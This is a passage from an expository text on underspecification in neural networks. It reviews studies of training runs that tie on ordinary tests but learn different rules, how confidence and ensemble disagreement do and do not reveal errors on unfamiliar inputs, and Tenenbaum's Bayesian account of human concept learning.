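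The first-symbol rule doesn't fit the training data. It labels every nested string correctly, but it also labels about half of the strings with unequal counts "true", so its overall accuracy would be about 75%. The 18 models scored at least 99%, so they must have used a more accurate rule on ordinary strings and fallen back on the first symbol only for kinds of strings that were absent from their training data.

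Li and colleagues suggest that this behaviour is left over from early in training. A model may learn the first-symbol rule because it is easy and partly right, then learn a better rule that overrides it on ordinary strings without removing it. All 18 models in this group were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, which normally weakens parts of a model that it no longer needs. All 60 with weight decay learned the equal-count rule. Many one-layer models also scored about 55% for a period before settling on equal counts. The researchers saved only a few snapshots of each run, so they could confirm the first-symbol behaviour at those moments but not in between.

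This complicates the usual definition of a rule that fits the data. The function these models computed over all strings fits the training data, but it amounts to two rules combined, which can't be detected by testing on ordinary strings.

### Depth, weight decay and the seed

Depth mattered most. One-layer models never learned the nested rule, two-layer models tended towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. Only about 2% of the two-layer models scored below 20%. Earlier studies had also found that transformers of medium depth were the most likely to learn hierarchical rules. The number of attention heads made no detectable difference. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60%, so none of them learned the equal-count rule.

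Weight decay made models with the same settings behave more alike, but the rule it favoured depended on the number of layers. It increased the preference for equal counts in one-layer and three-layer models, and the preference for nesting in two-layer models. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as many researchers believe, then which of the two rules is simpler depends on the network's depth. This fits badly with any account of simplicity bias in which the same rule is simplest for every network.

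The remaining differences came from chance. Li and colleagues compared models that shared every setting and differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of the data. Scores on the unfamiliar strings often differed by more than ten points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Neither starting weights nor data order had a clearly larger effect. Models also tended to settle on the nested rule late, often long after they had mastered the ordinary strings, much as some of Li and Webb's networks did with the comparison rule.

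### Reading the rule from ordinary inputs

Developers can't test a model on unfamiliar strings they haven't thought of. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether one could identify a model's rule from its internal activity on ordinary strings.

They looked at where each head directed its attention when the model reached the marker at the end of a string, where it gives its answer. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `())(` only the third position is a violation. Some heads gave every violation more attention than any other position, or gave every violation less. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head.

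Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings, which puts them on the nested side. But only 68% of the models on the nested side had such a head. The other 32% may apply the rule in a way that doesn't show up as a visible pattern in their attention.

The researchers also tested the method on models they had not used to develop it. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen model from the nested cluster above a randomly chosen model from outside the cluster, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

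| What the prediction used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the best guide when the researchers had already seen other models with the same depth and weight decay. For a new combination, the settings were close to useless, while the attention patterns still gave some information. A score of 0.73 would be a reasonable basis for deciding which models to test more carefully, but not for trusting a model without a test.

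### Why removing the pattern gave a different answer

Researchers usually check whether a component produces a behaviour by disabling it, which is called ablation. Li and colleagues forced every head in the models to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removed the hierarchical patterns. If those patterns carried out the nested rule, the models should have stopped following it.

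The result depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always gave more attention to violations. Models that had these heads on the unfamiliar strings followed the nested rule less closely after the researchers flattened the attention, as expected. *Sign-matching* heads attended to violations only if the whole string ended with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attended to the other positions. Models that had these heads on the unfamiliar strings followed the nested rule more closely after the same ablation. Sign-matching heads were a good indicator that a model followed the nested rule, even though they made it follow the rule less closely.

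Sign-matching heads were by far the more common type. They were also more frequent in models trained with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol behaviour. Li and colleagues guess that the heads are either a by-product of learning the nested rule or malfunctioning on unfamiliar strings. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones, so it is hard to describe what a head does without specifying the inputs.

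Testing the ablation only on ordinary strings would have missed these effects. Flattening the attention lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, and the size of that loss correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on other strings. A developer who disabled a component and saw almost no change on the held-out test could wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter.

The researchers repeated the exercise on 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turn English statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary both work for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models had the same settings and perfect held-out accuracy,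 and they again split into two clusters. In total, 59 of them had a head that attended to the main auxiliary on ordinary sentences. Of those 59, 76% were on the grammatical side, and 85% of all models on that side had the head. Disabling the heads changed almost nothing this time, so the reversal found with brackets is not general.

### Is the choice all-or-nothing?

Li and colleagues take their clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. Some 2018 experiments that McCoy and colleagues cite give this view some support. In one, a team trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on one unfamiliar set their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

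By the counts in the table above, 158 of the 270 models had bracket scores above 0% and below 90% and didn't belong to the first-symbol group. Only three answered "false" to every unfamiliar string, as the nested rule requires. Li and colleagues also checked whether each model stayed below 20% or above 80% for the rest of its training once it got there, and only 53% did. Models in the same cluster give similar answers, but many follow the rule only approximately. The plotting method keeps similar models together but doesn't preserve the distances between groups, so a gap on the plot is weak evidence that no models lie between the groups.

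The copies of BERT were even less clear-cut, with scores on swaps spread from 0% to 66%. Juneja and colleagues note that the link between basin and behaviour is continuous, since copies near the edge of the better basin behave a little more like those in the other one.

A model with a middling score could be applying the nested rule unreliably, or applying a third rule without error, as the first-symbol models did at 55%. Telling these cases apart requires checking which strings the model gets wrong and whether other models get the same ones wrong. Natural language allows more of these partial rules than brackets do, because a network can learn to handle word order in conjunctions without learning to handle it in passives.

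### Stress tests on working systems

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in systems like those that companies and hospitals deploy. They retrained each system with different random seeds, confirmed that the runs matched on the ordinary test, and then gave them *stress tests*, inputs chosen to probe one property.

For images, they used two networks that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. They trained ResNet-50, a common baseline, from scratch 50 times. They also did 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. One stress test used ordinary pictures with artificial damage at the highest strength. Another, ObjectNet, used pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

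| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

When images are pixelated, ResNet-50's average accuracy falls by 56 points and the spread between seeds grows from 0.1 to 2.4 points. Underspecification explains the growth in spread, but the fall in accuracy comes mostly from a defect that all the runs share, as it did in the colour-reading networks of Arjovsky and colleagues. Nearly all 50 runs probably scored between 15% and 25%, so picking the best seed would not have produced a network that classifies pixelated images well.

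Among the runs of one network, accuracy on the ordinary test had little or no detectable relation to accuracy on damaged pictures. Its relation to accuracy on ObjectNet was somewhat stronger, with rank correlations of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking.

Runs with similar scores can also give different answers. The ResNet-50 runs' scores on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points, but two runs gave different labels to 50.9% of its pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. For BiT, the figures were 25.3% and 9.4%.

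### Eyes and skin

The medical systems were designed for real use. The first looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times, changing only the random starting weights. The training pictures came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The ten runs differed more on the new camera, and a statistical test that allowed for its smaller sample (287 pictures against 3,712) gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the risks predicted by two of the runs with the true frequency of disease. The two runs' calibration curves were nearly the same for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth, so two systems that a hospital had no reason to choose between could give different risks to a patient photographed with the new camera.

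The evidence for the skin system, which identifies skin conditions from clinical photographs, is weaker. The researchers compared ten runs separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). To judge whether the runs differed more within a skin type than chance would produce, they shuffled the skin types among the pictures many times and measured how much the runs then differed.

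| Skin type | Pictures | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out, and with four independent tests and no real effect, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would turn up about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, which seems right. The results do support a practical warning that the outcome of auditing a single run can depend on which run is chosen, because some of the ten runs looked fairer across skin types than others.

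Arbitrary choices other than the random seed can matter too. Geneticists often predict a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so geneticists keep one representative from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives. The predictors were about equally accurate for the mostly British people whose data the researchers had used. Their accuracy varied much more for people the researchers classed as "non-British", and the predictors' ranking in one population was almost unrelated to their ranking in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

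### How much of the spread is real

A test set is finite, so runs with the same underlying accuracy will still get different scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated this noise from real differences by training an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. After full training, the runs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. But the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test pictures beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

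If a fraction ε of all runs get a particular picture wrong, and errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the error rate on *n* pictures is the sum of ε(1 − ε) over the pictures, divided by *n*². For these runs, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The remaining variance reflects real differences between the runs and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

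Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 runs on ImageNet. The real spread was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 points on a collection of sketches of the same objects. With a spread of 0.257 points, a batch of 50 runs will usually contain two that differ by more than a point on sketches. So on typical pictures the seeds differ almost entirely in which borderline cases they miss, whereas on sketches some seeds are better than others. The effect on sketches is still tiny next to the 66 points that separated the best and worst copies of BERT on swaps, so how much a seed matters outside the training distribution evidently depends a great deal on the task.

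### Larger and newer models

McCoy and colleagues kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues trained the large version of BERT (340 million weights) from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To see whether the models relied on gender stereotypes, they measured how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each profession in American labour statistics. The 100 models agreed with human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90, but their correlations with the labour statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The pretraining seed accounted for a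 significant part of that variation.

Larger models are not necessarily more consistent across training runs. Jordan fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated the real spread in accuracy at 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one. Some of this spread comes from unstable training, which other researchers have reduced by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer. Fine-tuning newer models can still give erratic results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares five seeds and reports variances that correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points on three language-understanding tasks, though these are small, ordinary tests.

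Pretraining itself looks more consistent. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated the pretraining of five language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed similarly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next word. The models first converged, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with size, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content, which one would expect the training text to determine less fully.

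The effects of starting weights and data order also overlap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-weight model that differed only in their starting weights had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076. Changing only the data order gave 0.0072 and changing both gave 0.0082, whereas two independent effects would have combined to about 0.0105. Any small disturbance seems to be enough to make a run diverge from the others. Fixing one seed while varying the other therefore removes little of the variation.

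Most of these measurements average over ordinary text or broad benchmarks, where rules that fit the same data should agree. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) is a recent exception that measures grammar separately. It tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before real text. Across three seeds, the gain averaged over a broad set of tasks was stable, between 1.7 and 1.9 points. On BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, and the models without the extra training differed from each other by 1.6 points.

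## What disagreement between models reveals and what it misses

Researchers could measure how training runs differ on unusual inputs because they knew the correct labels. A developer who has deployed a classifier usually has no labels for new inputs and needs to know which answers to distrust. The easiest sign to check is the classifier's own confidence. The developer can also train several classifiers on the same data and look for inputs on which their answers differ.

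### One model's confidence

A neural network computes a score for each class, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The highest percentage is the network's confidence. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 between the scores gives a confidence of 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

The gap can grow even on inputs unlike anything in training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in networks with ReLU units, it eventually grows as all of an input's features are multiplied by an increasing number α.

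1. Each ReLU unit is either active or silent on a given input, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. The regions are convex, so the growing input can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The rates differ between classes, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.
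4. The confidence therefore approaches 100%.

This holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights within a region. Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues still tested the idea on images by multiplying random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

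They also showed the network ordinary pictures that belonged to none of its ten classes, and compared it with a second network that they had trained to give low confidence on noise:

| Pictures | Mean confidence, normal training | Mean confidence, extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
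| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

The normally trained network was somewhat less confident about the foreign pictures, but not enough to be useful. A threshold that accepted 95% of its own test pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. The extra training lowered confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, but made almost no difference for pictures that resemble the training pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network, which guarantees low confidence in the original classes for inputs far enough from the data. A cow on a beach isn't far from the data in this sense, because its pixels have ordinary values.

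### Falling back to a constant guess

Other experiments suggest that networks make more cautious predictions on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found on eight data sets of images and text that a network's output often drifts towards one fixed answer as inputs become less like the training data. That answer is close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each label in training, so a network trained on equal numbers of cows and camels would drift towards 50% for each.

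On unfamiliar inputs, a network's output may approach the best constant guess because the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that, after training, respond mainly to a few directions. The activity that an unfamiliar input produces lies partly outside those directions, so it gets smaller at each layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds whatever the input is, and these add up to roughly the best constant guess.

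A developer can use this by choosing a training objective whose best constant guess is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a random guess at the class has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that falls back to its constant guess will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the pictures became more unusual, while ordinary classifiers given the same choice almost never did.

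Both results can be true. Hein and colleagues themselves measured a fall in average confidence on foreign pictures, from 95% to about 75–80%, and their theorem concerns inputs much further from the training data. The evidence from Kang and colleagues is also a little weaker than one would expect from the number of data sets, because for the product reviews they kept only the out-of-distribution texts that the model had misclassified, which would tend to lower confidence by itself.

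One of their exceptions matters more for ambiguous data. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces moved towards its constant guess when the researchers blurred the pictures, but away from it when they added speckled noise. It estimated higher ages for noisier pictures, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added more of the feature the network relied on. Likewise, a cow on a beach probably wouldn't push a classifier that has learned to go by the background towards its constant guess, because the sand is as clear as in any training picture.

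### Comparing several models

To build a *deep ensemble*, a developer trains the same network several times with different random seeds and averages the resulting networks' predicted probabilities. The individual predictions can distinguish cases that have the same average. Suppose four networks each give a murky shape on the horizon a 50% chance of being a cow. Shown a cow on a beach, two of them answer "cow" with 100% confidence and two answer "camel" with 100% confidence. The average is 50% in both cases, but only the disagreement about the beach cow shows that the networks have learned different rules.

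Ensembles also tend to be better calibrated than single networks, which are usually overconfident. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Comparison can even give an estimate of the error rate without any labels. Accuracy alone allows two networks with an error rate of ε to disagree at any rate from 0 to 2ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that in practice the disagreement rate is close to ε itself. These are averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

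| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The disagreement rate matched the error slightly less well when both runs were trained on the same images, as they are when a developer changes only the seed. The error was then up to about 30% higher than the disagreement rate across the network designs tested.

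Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. With two classes, the argument takes three steps.

1. Take all the inputs that a share *q* of runs label "cow". Two runs picked at random disagree on such an input with probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
2. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share *q* of these inputs really are cows. A random run mislabels a cow with probability 1 − *q* and a camel with probability *q*, so its average error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, the same number.
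3. The rates match for every value of *q*, so they match over all inputs together.

Suppose a share *q* = 0.8 of training runs assign an example to one of two classes. If the runs are calibrated as a group, 80% of such examples belong to that class. Two runs then disagree on an average of 32% of these examples, and a single run is wrong on an average of 32%, because a second run's answer and the true label follow the same odds.

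### What the calibration condition rules out

The calibration condition fails in the case that matters most here. Suppose each run learns to classify by either the animal or the background, and we test the runs on pictures of cows on beaches. Every picture shows a cow, so the ensemble would be calibrated only if every run answered "cow", but the runs that rely on the background would answer something else.

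| Share of runs that learned "background" | Average error on beach cows | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The rate at which two models disagree does not determine how accurate they are. Two models that disagree on 18% of examples could each have an error rate of 10% or 90%, and two that never disagree could both be right on every example or wrong on every example.

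Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires labelled data from the distribution being tested, which defeats the purpose of a method that needs no labels. They added this caveat after seeing a draft of *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, in which Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and also tested them on a similar collection that includes pictures from ImageNet. The ensemble's calibration was worse on the second collection, and on both it worsened as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more. Test error still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, so the relationship seems real, but calibration doesn't fully explain it.

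They also point out that the theorem holds for any classifier that outputs probabilities, so it doesn't need several models. The average confidence of one calibrated network would give the same kind of estimate. The disagreement rate also combines uncertainty from ambiguous inputs with uncertainty about the rule.

A developer who finds disagreement can compare the runs' individual answers. If the same runs are always on the same side, they may have learned different rules, while scattered disagreement suggests borderline cases. Jordan looked at two CIFAR-10 test pictures across his 60,000 runs, of which 36.2% labelled one correctly and 60.7% the other. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. Only five of about 50 million pairs of test pictures departed from independence by more than two percentage points. If half the runs had instead learned to classify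 by the animal and half by the background, 50% would get any two pictures of cows on beaches right, against 25% if the errors were independent.

Jiang and colleagues report mixed results out of distribution. They used pictures of the same seven classes in four styles, trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error for most pairs of styles. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

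### Agreement on the line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a different method, which doesn't assume calibration. Earlier work had found that when many models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points often fall on a straight line. Baek and colleagues made the same kind of plot for pairs of neural networks, replacing accuracy with how often the two networks gave the same answer. When the accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines nearly coincided. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can draw the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data.

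The plots rescale each percentage to a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 95% about 1.64). In the table, R² measures how closely the points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shifted data | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a remake of the CIFAR-10 test) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
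| CIFAR-10.2 (another remake) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

For a network with 95% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205 on the probit scale, or 88.6% accuracy. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes of the two lines differ by more than chance would explain, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points on the data sets where the linear relationships hold.

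The two lines seem to match only for neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, the agreements may still form a line, but not the same line as the accuracies.

The method works best where ambiguity does the least harm. When accuracies on ordinary and shifted data fall close to a line, networks with the same ordinary accuracy also do about equally well on the shifted data. On the cancer images, accuracies no longer followed a line, and networks that tied on the ordinary test had widely different accuracies on the new images, as expected under underspecification. The rates of agreement between networks no longer followed a line either, which is a useful warning because a developer can detect it without labels.

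Accuracy can still collapse when agreement rates lie on a line, though. Suppose all of a developer's networks learned "background" and differ only on murky pictures. They would agree with one another about as often on pictures of cows on beaches as on ordinary pictures, so their agreement rates would lie near a line with a slope of 1. That line would predict almost no loss of accuracy, but nearly every answer about the cows on beaches would be wrong. This would break the pattern that Baek and colleagues found, but that pattern describes the shifts they tested, and they mention other work that found ordinary and shifted accuracy moving in opposite directions.

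In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, including the agreement method, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. The data sets covered more kinds of shift than earlier studies, which had relied heavily on pictures with artificial damage such as blur or fog. Most of the methods did well on these pictures but generally failed on natural shifts, such as changes of background, camera location or the people shown.

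### When the models share a mistake

Two classifiers can stand in three relations on an input from outside the training data. They can disagree, agree and be right, or agree and be wrong. The rules from the cow example produce all three:

| First classifier | Second classifier | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | agree and right | agree and right |
| Animal | Background | disagree | disagree |
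| Animal | Both | disagree | agree and right |
| Background | Both | agree and wrong | disagree |
| Background | Background | agree and wrong | agree and wrong |

Comparing classifiers' answers reveals only whether they disagree. Disagreement shows that a picture is worth labelling, but not which classifier is right. When the classifiers agree, the developer can't tell whether they are right without a label. In the fourth row, the developer would find the problem by testing on camels but not by testing on cows.

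How often real models agree and are wrong depends on how strongly their shared inductive bias favours one rule. Lee and colleagues argue that an ordinary ensemble doesn't escape simplicity bias, because each member has it, which is why they train models to disagree on purpose. The repeated-training experiments of McCoy and colleagues and of D'Amour and colleagues contain the numbers needed to check how well disagreement would have warned their developers:

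| Classifier and test | Average error | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary sentence pairs | about 16% | 6.9% |
| BERT, passives that break the shortcut | 99% | at most about 2% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

In every row the disagreement rate is well below the error. On ObjectNet, a developer who used ResNet-50's disagreement to estimate its error would expect about half the answers to be right, but only a quarter are. On the passives the estimate is almost useless. Disagreement there must be low, because with two possible answers, two copies disagree only when one of them is right, and the copies were right about 1% of the time on average.

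The same figures give a lower limit on how many mistakes two runs share. Let their error rates be *a* and *b* and their disagreement rate *d*. The sum *a* + *b* counts every input that both get wrong twice and every input that only one gets wrong once. Inputs that only one gets wrong are at most a share *d*, since the runs must disagree there. So the share that both get wrong is at least

(*a* + *b* − *d*) / 2

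Two copies of BERT each get about 16% of ordinary sentence pairs wrong and disagree on 6.9%, so both are wrong on at least (16 + 16 − 6.9) / 2, or about 12.5%. When one copy is wrong, the other is therefore wrong too at least 78% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap probably comes from wrong or doubtful labels, which every good classifier will appear to get wrong. Such labels can't explain the errors on the passives, where the correct label follows from grammar.

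Comparing different architectures instead of different seeds doesn't always help. Shah and colleagues trained four image networks on pictures that each paired a digit with a vehicle. All four relied on the digit, so any two of them would have agreed on nearly every shuffled image.

More runs can reveal another rule only if the training procedure sometimes produces one. If one run in ten learns "animal" and the rest learn "background", a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one "animal" run. If one in a hundred does, the developer needs 299, and if none does, no number is enough. None of the 100 copies of BERT scored above 4% on the difficult passives, but at the usual 95% confidence level, this is still compatible with about 3% of seeds producing a copy that handles them properly.

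## How people learn concepts from a few examples and differ at the edges

When classifiers disagree, a developer usually asks people for the right label. But people also learn most of their concepts from examples that fit more than one rule. They often settle on a sensible rule after three or four examples, but different people sometimes choose different rules.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100, following a simple concept such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". He showed them one or four randomly chosen numbers that the program accepted. They then rated the probability that it would accept each of 30 other numbers.

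After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9 and 6, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit those examples. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which have no simple mathematical property in common, they accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three steps beyond the largest or smallest example.

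### The size principle

Tenenbaum explains these results with a Bayesian learner, which gives every rule a probability before seeing any examples (the *prior*). It then revises that probability by multiplying it by the *likelihood*, the probability of getting these examples if the rule is correct. If the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that the program accepts, then under a rule that accepts *k* numbers, each example has a likelihood of 1/*k*, and *n* examples together have a likelihood of (1/*k*)ⁿ.

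There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100.

| Examples so far | Likelihood under "powers of two" | Likelihood under "even numbers" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/6 | 1/50 | 8.3 |
| 16, 8 | 1/36 | 1/2,500 | 69 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 1/216 | 1/125,000 | 579 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/1,296 | 1/6,250,000 | 4,823 |

If the concept were "even numbers", four random examples would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. Tenenbaum calls the advantage this gives to rules that cover fewer numbers the *size principle*. A learner that only eliminates rules would have no reason to prefer "powers of two" to "even numbers", because both fit all four examples.

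By itself, the size principle would favour rules that are too narrow. The rule "exactly 2, 8, 16 and 64" accepts only four numbers, so its likelihood is 1/256, about five times that of "powers of two". The prior has to offset this advantage. Tenenbaum's model includes 5,083 rules, nearly all of them ranges of consecutive numbers, and gives contrived lists like this one zero prior probability. Half of the prior probability goes to mathematical rules and half to ranges, with ranges of intermediate length favoured. The prior is the learner's inductive bias, and it serves the purpose that Goodman gave to entrenchment.

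### Averaging over the rules that remain

The learner can estimate the probability that a new number belongs to the concept without choosing one rule, by adding the probabilities of all the rules that include that number. Suppose the learner considers only four rules, with equal priors: powers of two (6 numbers), squares (10), numbers from 10 to 20 (11) and even numbers (50). After seeing 16, their probabilities are 44%, 26%, 24% and 5%. The examples 8, 2 and 64 then eliminate the squares and the range, and raise the probability of powers of two to 99.98%.

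| New number | Rules that include it | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | powers of two, even numbers | 49% | 100% |
| 9 | squares | 26% | 0% |
| 17 | 10 to 20 | 24% | 0% |
| 6 | even numbers | 5% | 0.02% |
| 87 | none | 0% | 0% |

Every rule gives a definite yes or no for every number, so the intermediate values in the third column come entirely from uncertainty about which rule is correct. The values rank the numbers in the same order as people's ratings, since 8 fits the same two rules as 32. People's ratings were closer together than these values, as expected if people consider many more rules.

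Tenenbaum tested which parts of the model mattered by removing them one at a time. The full model's predictions matched people's average ratings with an R² of 0.91. Without the size principle, R² fell to 0.74, because the model handled single examples well but its predictions did not become more definite after four. A model that used the size principle but relied on just the smallest rule that fit the examples reached 0.47. It did well on 16, 8, 2 and 64 but generalized too narrowly after 16 alone.

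The first experiment had only eight participants, but a second with a different task gave similar results. People saw one or three photographs labelled with an invented word such as "blicket" and picked out other blickets from 24 objects. After one example they generalised loosely, by similarity. After three Dalmatians they mostly kept to Dalmatians, and after three dogs of different kinds they accepted dogs in general. The full model fitted these results with an R² of 0.98.

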